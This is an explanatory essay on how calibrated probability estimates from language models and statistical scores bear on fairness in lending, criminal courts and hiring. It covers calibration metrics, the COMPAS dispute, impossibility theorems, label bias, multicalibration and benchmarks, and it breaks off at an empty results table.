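# Calibrated uncertainty in language models used for court, credit and hiring decisions, and its effect on fairness

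## What it means for a model to state its uncertainty about a person

A language model is a system trained on text that answers prompts in words or numbers. A lender might give the model a loan applicant's income, debts and payment history, ask how likely the applicant is to repay, and get the answer "82% likely to repay". A court could similarly ask how likely a defendant is to be rearrested, and an employer could ask how likely an applicant is to do well in the job. These estimates are calibrated if they match what later happens, so that about 82 of every 100 applicants given an 82% chance of repaying do repay. If the estimates are poorly calibrated, people can lose a loan, a job or their freedom because of a wrong number, and some people may be affected more than others.

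Lenders and courts have used numbers like this for decades, but theirs came from statistical scores, formulas that analysts fit to records of past borrowers or defendants. A language model can produce a percentage without such records, even for a lender whose customers appear nowhere in its training text, and nothing in its answer shows which group of people the percentage describes.

### What the 82% could mean

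The obvious reading of 82% is the chance of the outcome, meaning that of all the applicants whose files look like this one, 82 in 100 will repay. Such a number is a risk score. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) gives a hiring example, in which somebody prompts a model with an applicant's CV and asks how likely the person is to perform well. Some applicants with the same features will do well and others won't, so a good score has to reflect that variation.

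But 82% could also be the chance that the model's judgement is right. *Confidence over Time* (2026) uses "confidence" only in this sense, as an estimate of whether one particular response is correct. For a yes/no outcome, it is easy to convert one reading into the other. If an applicant has an 82% chance of repaying, the judgement "will repay" has the same chance of being right, and if an applicant has a 30% chance of repaying, the judgement "won't repay" has a 70% chance of being right. A loan officer who sees "70% confidence" beside the second applicant's name could mistake it for the chance of repayment, which is only 30%. The conversion isn't possible when the judgement is a label such as "moderate risk". A model may give an applicant that label with 95% confidence, but no later event will settle whether it was correct.

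A 30% chance of default might be based on thousands of similar borrowers or on almost no data, and neither reading distinguishes the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) separates the weight of evidence (how much there is) from its balance (which way it points). Peden (2018) keeps the economist John Maynard Keynes's term, "weight of argument", partly because lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance.

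A standard example is an urn with 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third. The chance of drawing blue could be anything from zero to two thirds, though one third is a natural guess. In experiments, many people prefer to bet on red rather than blue.

A stated 30% risk of default doesn't show how much evidence the estimate rests on, which determines how far it should move when new evidence arrives. If it rests on the equivalent of five past borrowers, one more default raises it to about 42%. If it rests on 5,000, one more default raises it to only 30.01%. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested six frontier models of that year on estimating quantities from real-world data, and found that their starting estimates were about as informative as five samples from that data. The tasks did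 not involve loan or court files, so this figure is only a hint of how little evidence may support a model's estimates in those settings.

### Doubt that more knowledge would remove, and doubt that it wouldn't

A model's uncertainty about a person has two sources. Irreducible uncertainty remains because the known facts about the person do not determine the outcome. Model uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge or data. For example, a model would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias, but in the second case the 50% reflects a lack of knowledge about the coin.

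Some uncertainty about a person's future is irreducible because it depends on events that have not happened yet. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study. Hundreds of researchers had already tried to predict outcomes for the children in that study, including their school grades at 15, from 12,942 pieces of information collected by age nine. On grades, the best algorithm scored 0.19, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect prediction. The interviews revealed some of the reasons. One girl's father had died after the data were collected. One boy spent a single term in online school in the basement, where he often played video games, and reported a grade average of 1.75 when the prediction was 3.15. No algorithm could have found these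 events in the data, because they happened after age nine. A lender deciding on a five-year loan likewise cannot know what will happen to the borrower during those years.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such outcomes unpredictable, because error is irreducible only relative to the information at hand, and better measurement could shrink it. They are right, but this weakens the interview study less than it might seem to, since Lundberg and colleagues also hold that irreducible error changes only when somebody changes the task, for instance by measuring other things about the person. For a lender, the error is irreducible only given the information in the applicant's file. A bank that collected more information could reduce it, though whether the bank should do so is a separate question.

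An outsider usually can't tell from a model's stated probability whether the case is truly ambiguous or the model is failing to distinguish between clear cases. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, or half of the scans that get 50% may clearly need a cast while the other half clearly don't, and the model can't tell them apart. The 50% is calibrated in both situations, because half of the patients need casts. Independent opinions from two doctors on each scan would reveal the difference, because the doctors would often disagree about ambiguous scans and always agree about clear ones. But a court can't release the same defendant again under the same conditions, and a lender can't repeat a loan that way, so ordinary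 records have only one outcome per person and can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Measuring calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if P(outcome | score = r) = r for every value r the model gives. Calibration is always relative to a population. Cruz and colleagues point out that a score can't in general be calibrated to different populations at once, so they began each prompt by stating that the person was a US resident who had answered a survey in 2018. A score of 82% may be right for a bank's mortgage customers but far off for a payday lender's. A score can also be calibrated for a whole population but miscalibrated within one race or sex.

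The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts people into bins of similar scores and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | average score in bin b − share with the outcome in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of people in bin b, N is the total, and the sum runs over all bins.

Suppose a model gives 100 borrowers a 0.9 chance of default, and 70 of them default. It gives another 100 a 0.3 chance, and 30 of them default. The gap between the predicted and actual default rates is 0.20 in the high bin and zero in the low bin. Each bin holds half the borrowers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The ECE is an average over all 200 borrowers, but the model is wrong only about the 100 in the high bin, whose risk it overstates by 20 percentage points.

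ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. Overconfidence does, and it is the average confidence in the chosen answer minus the share of answers that are right. In the example, the model chooses "default" for the first hundred people, with confidence 0.9, and "repay" for the second hundred, with confidence 0.7. It is right for 70 people in each group, so its average confidence is 0.80, its accuracy 0.70 and its overconfidence 0.10. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and found that 11 models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They also compute ECE from confidence in the chosen answer, whereas Cruz and colleagues compute it from the model's estimated chance of the outcome, so ECE figures from different papers are not always comparable.

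Ranking ability is separate from calibration. It is measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random person with the outcome has a higher score than a random person without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving all of a calibrated model's scores would leave its AUC unchanged, but the model would no longer be calibrated.

The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower Brier score is better.

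A simpler model than the one above gives every borrower the base rate, which is the share of the whole group that defaults. Here that is 100 out of 200, or 0.5.

| Scores for the 200 borrowers | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one hundred, 0.3 for the other | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 for everyone (the base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 for one hundred, 0.3 for the other | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

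Predicting the base rate for everyone is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish one borrower from another. A lender who looked only at ECE would still prefer it to the first model, which sorts people in a sensible order. The first model has the better Brier score. Lundberg and colleagues split squared error, which for yes/no outcomes is the Brier score, into an irreducible part and a part they call learning error. If the files cannot sort borrowers more finely than these two groups, the irreducible part is 0.21. Learning error then adds 0.02 for the first model and 0.04 for the base rate.

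Nobody knows the irreducible part of a Brier score on real data, so nobody can tell how good a score of 0.21 is. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the cases. One memo describes a healthcare company in a contracting economy, with strong cash flow, limited access to refinancing and three customers who supply 80.7% of its revenue. By construction, companies that fit this memo default within a year with probability 0.123. A model that answers 1% is wrong about such a company, even though the company will probably survive, which would make the answer look accurate.

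### Why good results on trivia don't carry over

Many tests of calibration use questions with an answer key. A trivia question has one right answer, so a model with enough knowledge should be close to 100% sure of it, and any remaining doubt is model uncertainty. But even the best possible reader of the loan file would still answer 82%.

The more trivia questions a model gets right, the less harm it does by pushing its probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and it can even look better calibrated. If it does the same with loan files, it turns moderate risks into near certainties. Cruz and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about people in US census data. They found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, pushed the models' probabilities towards the extremes whether or not the person's details settled the answer.

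Michael and colleagues tested eleven models on both kinds of question. Ten were underconfident on science trivia. The models also guessed a person's age at death from sex and minimum age alone, and stated the chance that the guess would fall within a given number of years. Even the best possible guesses would succeed only 56.8% of the time on average. For guesses within one year, the models stated a 34.2% chance of success where official US life tables implied 9.6%, an overconfidence nobody could have predicted from the trivia results. The models built for step-by-step reasoning did much better on this task than the ordinary chat models, so the failure isn't inevitable.

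### How to get a number out of a language model

Language models commonly express uncertainty in four ways: internal probabilities, a written percentage, words of doubt, and agreement among repeated answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares all four.

**Answer probabilities.** A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Cruz and colleagues offered two options, A and B, and divided the probability of the letter A by the combined probability of both letters. They repeated this with the options in the other order and averaged the results, because models tend to favour options in certain positions. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that these probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models.

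Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, explain a deeper objection with the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Anyone who has to predict a toss should say "heads" every time, so a model trained to give the best response should put all its probability on "heads". That 100% is a sensible policy for answering, not an estimate of how often the coin lands heads. In the same way, a model could put 99% on "will repay" for an applicant with an 82% chance of repaying. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat this gap as a failure of calibration.

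The probability a model assigns to an answer also changes with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability of fixed answers from five open models after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Michael and colleagues observe that once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of C is no longer a good measure of the model's uncertainty.

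**Stated confidence** is a probability that the model writes when the user asks for one. Wagner and Abend favour this method because, when a model is asked for a chance, the most accurate answer is the chance itself. They concede that current models often report it badly. Kim and Kang found that changing the prompt could reverse which method looked better calibrated in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset they tried. Their questions had answer keys, though, so the coin argument still seems the better guide for predictions about people.

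The confidence figures that models write are coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that one model used only eight different values when sorting texts into categories, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. If a lender using such a model moved its cut-off from 94% to 96%, the decision would change for every applicant scored at 95%. A model's figures for competing answers may also add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave their confidence in four options, only one of which could be right, and the totals averaged between 135% and 315%. A lender could run a simple check by asking separately for the chance of repayment and the chance of default, and seeing whether they add up to 100%.

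A model may write "likely" or "I am not very sure", and someone then has to convert the words into numbers. One scale, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), assigns 60–70% to "likely" and 90–100% to "almost certain". *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes its scale from a review of the numbers that people attach to 35 such expressions. A larger problem than choosing a scale is that the wording may reflect a learned style of communication, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) warns. A cautious phrase about an applicant would then not be evidence that the model is uncertain.

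**Agreement among repeated answers.** The user asks the same question many times and counts how often each answer appears. This works with any model, but it takes more computation, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on a set of hard science questions, one model was confidently wrong on 28% of the cases for every person who ran the test. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain answer positions. Agreement can also overstate how certain a prediction about a person is. If "will repay" is the better guess, a model can give it twenty times out of twenty for an applicant whose chance of repaying is 82%.

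Decision models such as Jev are a newer kind of system that returns probabilities over options the caller sets, without writing any text. Their probabilities need to be checked against outcomes, as any other model's do.

### Where these systems are in use

A language model can contribute to a decision by scoring a person, ranking people against each other, or summarising a file for someone else to judge. If a summary leaves out a doubt that was in the file, it changes the reader's estimate, even though it contains no percentage.

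In courts and lending, the best-known risk numbers are still statistical scores, such as COMPAS for defendants and FICO for borrowers in the United States. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing judges' bail decisions with a machine-learning model could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no rise in crime, and that model was also fitted to past cases. The older method is still worth using where outcome records exist, because a standard statistical model that Cruz and colleagues fitted to 1.5 million census records predicted income with an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero. There is little public evidence of language models producing the risk number itself in a courtroom or a bank.

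Hiring is better documented. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, an investigation from July 2026, cites an estimate that 90% of employers use automated systems to rank, prioritise or reject candidates, though this includes much simpler software than language models. The organisation tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which both give each CV a match score. Talenteria says on its website that it uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for initial screening, among other tasks, but Privacy International could not establish how much of the scoring ChatGPT does. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough to decide between an interview and a rejection. Neither platform explained much about how it calculated its scores, so a recruiter who sees a high match score cannot tell whether it is the candidate's chance of doing well in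 the job, a degree of confidence, or a measure of how closely the CV resembles the advertisement.

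## What theory says about calibrated scores and fairness

Suppose a judge sees a man and a woman who both have risk scores of 70% for rearrest. If the score is calibrated for each sex, 70 of every 100 men and 70 of every 100 women with that score will be rearrested, so the judge can read it the same way for both. If the true rates were 80% for the men and 50% for the women, a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the two differently, and a judge who didn't know would be too harsh on the woman. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give this as the reason to want calibration within groups. It is probably the strongest argument that calibration matters for fairness as well as for accuracy.

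Group calibration means that P(outcome | score = r, group = g) = r for every score r and group g. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a looser version, in which people with the same score must have the same outcome rate in every group, but that rate need not equal the score. This version suits COMPAS, a statistical score for defendants in US courts, because its scores range from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

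A score can fail this test for women. ProPublica, an American news organisation, followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years after COMPAS scored them (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 2016). Of the women with a high-risk score, 47.5% had a new arrest, compared with 61.2% of the men. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain how this can happen in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). Women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime later, so a formula that leaves out sex overstates their risk. Removing a protected trait can therefore make scores less fair. Wisconsin avoids this problem by using separate tools for men and women. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, also offered a version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

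### The dispute over COMPAS

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked which defendants were arrested again within two years. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high", and ProPublica counted medium and high together as higher risk.

The analysis uses three rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with no new arrest who were labelled higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest who were labelled low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher risk who had a new arrest.

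| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate of new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| New arrests among people labelled low risk | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded from the false positive and false negative rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe replied that the positive predictive values were about the same, so a higher-risk label meant the same thing for both races.

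Both calculations were right, because they divide the same errors by different totals. COMPAS gave a higher-risk label to 805 black defendants who had no new arrest. They were 45% of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of the 2,174 black defendants with a higher-risk label. Among white defendants with a higher-risk label, 41% had no new arrest. The 45% matters to a black defendant who won't be arrested again, because it is the chance of being labeled higher-risk anyway. A judge can't know in advance who will be arrested again, and so cares about how often a higher-risk label is wrong.

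According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake in building ProPublica's dataset raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorts the predictive values, but it hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

The last row of the table weakens Northpointe's argument. Among defendants labeled low-risk, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again, so the label did not mean quite the same thing for both groups. In *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025) reanalyzed the same data to see when such differences appear. They could detect no racial difference in the first months among people with the same risk label. After about nine months they found one in the low-risk group, and it remained when they compared people with identical scores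 from 1 to 10. Whether COMPAS counts as calibrated by race therefore depends partly on how long researchers follow people.

### Why equal predictive values lead to unequal error rates

The gap in error rates was not a peculiarity of COMPAS, and simple counting shows why. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will have a new arrest. The score flags a share 1 − FNR of those people, so it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

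FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of a score's flags are correct and the score misses 40% of the people who will have a new arrest. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so the score flags 300 of the 500 people who will have a new arrest and 200 of the 500 who won't, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second, the base rate is 30%, so it flags 180 of the 300 who will have a new arrest and 120 of the 700 who won't, a false positive rate of 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but people who won't have a new arrest are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

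Chouldechova concludes that when two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV), they can't have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The only exception in the formula is a score whose flags are all correct, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

Somebody who wants equal false positive rates therefore has to give up something else. Chouldechova calculates that, for COMPAS, keeping the positive predictive value (PPV) equal while lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 28% to around 70%. Most black defendants who reoffend would then not be rated high risk. In at least some cases, she prefers to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Even small differences in PPV leave much more room to bring the error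 rates together.

Chouldechova also shows how the gap could affect sentences, using an imaginary rule that gives the shortest allowed sentence to people labelled low risk and the longest to people labelled high risk. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between two groups is then the length of the allowed range times the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and a range of 0 to 12 months, black defendants with no new arrest would have served about two and a half months more on average than white defendants with none. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the difference in false positive rates. The odds of a higher-risk label for a black defendant with no new arrest were 2.6 times those for a white one, and still 1.7 times after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

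### The same conflict without a cut-off

A language model can give a percentage and leave the cut-off to the user, so one might hope that it escapes the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They consider scores that are probabilities and ask for three things at once:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who will have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
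- People who won't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its members who will have the outcome, and x the average score of those who won't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If the base rate is 50%, x equals 1 − y. If it is 30%, x is about 0.43 × (1 − y). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction. If the two groups have the same base rate, the equations are identical, and a score can meet all three conditions, for example by giving everyone the base rate.

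Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only two exceptions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Their model assumes that the scorer knows the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts. No real scorer knows this, and the conflict arises even with that knowledge. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, so it covers human judges and language models as well as formulas.

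The size of the gap depends on how uncertain the predictions are. Suppose people who will have the outcome get an average score of 0.6 in both groups. The average for people who will not have it is then 0.40 in the group with the 50% base rate and 0.17 in the group with the 30% base rate. If better information raises the 0.6 to 0.9, those averages fall to 0.10 and 0.04, and the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.06 with the same base rates. But no model can remove all uncertainty about a person's future, so some of the gap would remain.

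Whether the gap is unfair is a separate question. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) describe a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts were well calibrated. The mayor of the rainy city could still complain that her two sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while the other city's sunny days were given 20%. Nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the complaint seems misplaced. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that, more generally, accurate scores will produce different error rates when the spread of risk differs between groups.

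The rain example shows that unequal error rates don't prove that a forecaster did anything wrong. It is less useful for judging harm, because a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble may lose months of freedom over a high risk score, and a wrong forecast does no such harm to a sunny day. Kleinberg and colleagues don't say which condition to give up. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues for combining the competing measures in a weighted sum, but choosing the weights is still a moral decision.

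### How a calibrated score can shut out a whole group

Calibrated scores can cause fairness problems even when groups have equal base rates. Suppose two groups of 1,000 loan applicants both repay at a rate of 60%, and a lender approves anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. The lender's detailed records on one group separate 500 people who repay at 90% from 500 who repay at 30%. Its records on the other group are too thin to distinguish its members, so everyone in it gets a score of 60%.

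| | Detailed records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying | 90% for half, 30% for half | 60% for everyone |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Ranking ability (AUC) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Approved | 500 | 0 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 150 | 600 |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the lender approves half of one group and nobody in the other. A check for group calibration would not detect this problem, but comparing the groups' AUCs would, which is a good reason to report ranking ability for each group alongside calibration.

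Whether thin records hurt people depends on whether the group's average is above or below the cut-off. If the lender approved anyone above 50%, everyone in the thin-records group would get a loan, including the 400 who will default.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender's algorithm that is tuned to predict repayment where the profits are and gives every member of a poorer community the same low probability, so those who could repay never get the chance to show it. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank can do this deliberately by scoring people by neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history. It can then refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. The scores will still be calibrated as long as majority and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates. This is close to redlining, the illegal practice of denying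 loans by area. A careless designer who leaves out useful information can have the same effect, and so could a language model that gave a near-average probability whenever a file contained little information.

### Arrest is not crime

Calibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, and the records may be wrong in ways that differ between groups, a problem called label bias. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show who was arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many of the people recorded in the COMPAS data as not reoffending may have committed new crimes without being caught.

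Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other. Arrest rates are then 20% and 10%. A score calibrated to arrests will be twice as high on average for the more heavily policed group, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. More arrest data wouldn't reveal the error, because every check would rely on arrest records. The impossibility results also depend on base rates, so if part of the gap between 51% and 39% in Broward County comes from policing, part of the conflict between the fairness measures does too.

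There is good reason to think this happens. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, particularly for minor drug use. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) explains that these differences also undermine comparisons between people with similar arrest histories, because someone from a heavily policed group may have the same record after committing fewer crimes. The paper uses national surveys of crime victims and drug use to estimate how many offences never led to an arrest.

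A common remedy is to predict only arrests for violent crime, which researchers had regarded as much less biased. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for violent crimes also varies with the offender's race, so this remedy removes less bias than expected.

Label bias can make a more complex model worse than a simple one at predicting behaviour. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) compares the two kinds of model in a simulation where the true behaviour is known. The complex model always predicted arrests better, but in some settings it predicted behaviour worse. The likely reason is that the extra facts it uses can carry information about policing. A person's address may help to predict arrest mainly because it shows where officers patrol. A language model that reads a defendant's whole file has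 access to all the details of this kind in it.

The same problem can arise in hiring. If an employer measures job performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors rate some groups unfairly, a model that predicts those ratings perfectly will reproduce the unfairness.

### What happens when a score becomes a yes or no

Even with accurate records and perfectly calibrated scores, a cut-off can undo what calibration achieved. Suppose a court flags everyone with a risk of at least 50%. In group A, half of the people have a risk of 90% and half have 10%. In group B, half have 60% and half have 20%. Flagged people then have a 90% risk in group A and a 60% risk in group B, while unflagged people have a 10% risk in group A and a 20% risk in group B. If a judge sees only the flag, the same flag means a different risk for each group, which group calibration was supposed to prevent.

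*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) shows how to restore equal meaning, which the field calls sufficiency. Flagged people must have the same outcome rate in each group, and so must unflagged people. Benger and Ligett calculate which pairs of rates are achievable in each group, then choose the most accurate rule from the pairs achievable in both. The rule has to know each person's group and sometimes has to decide at random.

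In the example, the most accurate such rule leaves group B alone and makes the flags in group A less reliable. It uses a lottery to flag 94% of the people in group A whose risk is 90% and 56% of those whose risk is 10%. A flag then means a 60% risk in both groups and no flag means 20%, but the share of wrong decisions in group A rises from 10% to 35%. Accuracy would fall less if the groups' scores were more similar, but it is hard to imagine a court defending the lottery to a defendant. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that American constitutional law treats government decisions based explicitly on race as suspect. Giving the judge the probability would be simpler, because a calibrated probability means the same risk in both groups even when a flag doesn't.

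### Calibration for many overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated for each sex and each age group and still be wrong for every combination of the two. Suppose 40% of younger women and older men repay their loans, while 80% of older women and younger men do, and the four groups are the same size. A model that gives everyone a 60% chance of repaying is calibrated for each sex and each age group, but its score is 20 points too high or too low for each of the four groups.

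Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration to deal with this. A score is α-calibrated on a group if, among members with any given score v, the average true probability is within α of v (the formal definition allows exceptions for a small fraction of members). It is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. The groups can overlap and don't have to involve race or sex. The collection might include every group defined by a combination of four facts in the file, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out.

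If any rule in the collection can identify the creditworthy members of a poor community, a multicalibrated score must be calibrated for those members, so a lender can't simply give them the community's average score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing score can be adjusted to be multicalibrated without making it less accurate.

Multicalibration works only for groups large enough to measure, and the data needed rises steeply as the smallest group shrinks. Calibration on every conceivable group would require almost perfect predictions, which no limited sample can support. Multicalibration helps when the file contains facts that the model ignored, but not in the thin-records example, where nothing in the file separates the people who will repay from those who won't. If the recorded outcomes are biased, a multicalibrated score will match the biased records in every group. Hébert-Johnson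 and colleagues state that they address only the unfairness that arises when a model learns from data, not the unfairness already in the data.

### When two good models disagree about one person

All of these definitions describe groups, but a lender has to decide about one person. A self-employed applicant of 30 who is new to the city might belong to three groups with repayment rates of 85%, 70% and 55%. Nobody can look up the applicant's own rate, because the loan happens only once. Narrowing the group by adding more facts eventually leaves too few past borrowers to estimate a rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

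Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that two models can be multicalibrated on the same groups and still disagree substantially about many individuals. One model could give an applicant an 85% chance of repaying and the other 55%, and a lender's decision would depend on which model it bought. If both models fit the data equally well, it is hard to see how the lender could justify a refusal.

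Roth and colleagues reply that two such models can't both be as good as they look, provided that enough people are affected. The disagreement itself shows where to test them. Their procedure takes two models and repeats these steps:

1. Find the people on whom the models differ by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher score from those to whom the second does.
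3. In each of these two sets, compare both models' average predictions with the actual share of people who had the outcome. When the sets are large, at least one model must be clearly wrong in one of them.
4. Shift that model's scores in that set so that their average is right.

For example, two models might disagree about 1,000 of 10,000 defendants. The first gives them an average risk of 60%, and the second gives them 30%. If 35% of them are arrested again, the first model is 25 points too high, and the procedure lowers its scores for those people by 0.25. Its Brier score over all 10,000 defendants falls by 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006. Every correction lowers one model's Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and a Brier score can't go below zero, so the process must eventually stop. When it does, the models agree within the tolerance on all but a small share of people.

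Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) first tested the procedure in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They used five datasets, including COMPAS and a set of German credit records, and built pairs of models with similar accuracy but conflicting predictions. The corrections converged quickly, and the models in each pair ended up with almost identical predictions. When only one model in a pair was accurate for a large enough minority group, reconciling the two raised accuracy for that group, whereas averaging them might not. The tests used models fitted to past cases, so they don't show how language models would behave.

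The procedure guarantees that forecasters will agree, but not that they will be right. Roth and colleagues give the example of a place where it rains on half of all days. Forecasters who all say 50% will agree with each other, even if it was already determined which days would be wet. If someone comes along who can predict the wet days, the others will have to change their forecasts, but until then the data don't require them to.

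A harder objection concerns a man whom Roth and colleagues call Kasey. The models might agree on 99% of people, but Kasey is in the other 1%, so their agreement about everyone else doesn't help him. Roth and colleagues concede that they can say nothing about Kasey's true probability. They can promise that there are few people like him, so a court could feasibly send those cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the defendant.

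This is a reasonable policy, but it relies on somebody knowing that Kasey's case is disputed, and a lender or court that runs only one model won't know. The guarantee also doesn't restrict who is in the remaining 1%. If they all came from one small minority, the models could disagree about a large part of that minority and still meet the overall target. The procedure also needs recorded outcomes for many similar people, and a lender that turned to a language model because it lacked past records won't have them.

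## Benchmarks that compare stated probabilities with known outcomes

A lender without past records can't test a language model on its own customers, but researchers can test one on other people whose outcomes they know. The largest such test uses census answers. Two later tests use life tables and simulated companies, which let researchers calculate the right probability for each question.

### Predicting income from census answers

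Cruz and colleagues built folktexts, a software package that turns rows of US census data into prompts. Its main task is to predict whether a working person earned more than $50,000 in a year. The prompt gives ten facts: age, sex, race, place of birth, education, marital status, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours and position in the household. The test set has 160,000 people from the 2018 survey, and 37% of them earned more than $50,000. The researchers gave the 17 language models no examples. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression and an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees, to data from 1.5 million other respondents.

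The researchers asked each question in two ways. The multiple-choice prompt offered "below $50,000" and "above $50,000", and they calculated the score from the probabilities the model assigned to these answers. The written-number prompt asked for the probability that the person earned more than $50,000. They began the answer with "0." so the model only had to supply the digits.

| Income task | ECE, multiple choice | ECE, written number | AUC, multiple choice | AUC, written number |
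|---|---|---|---|---|
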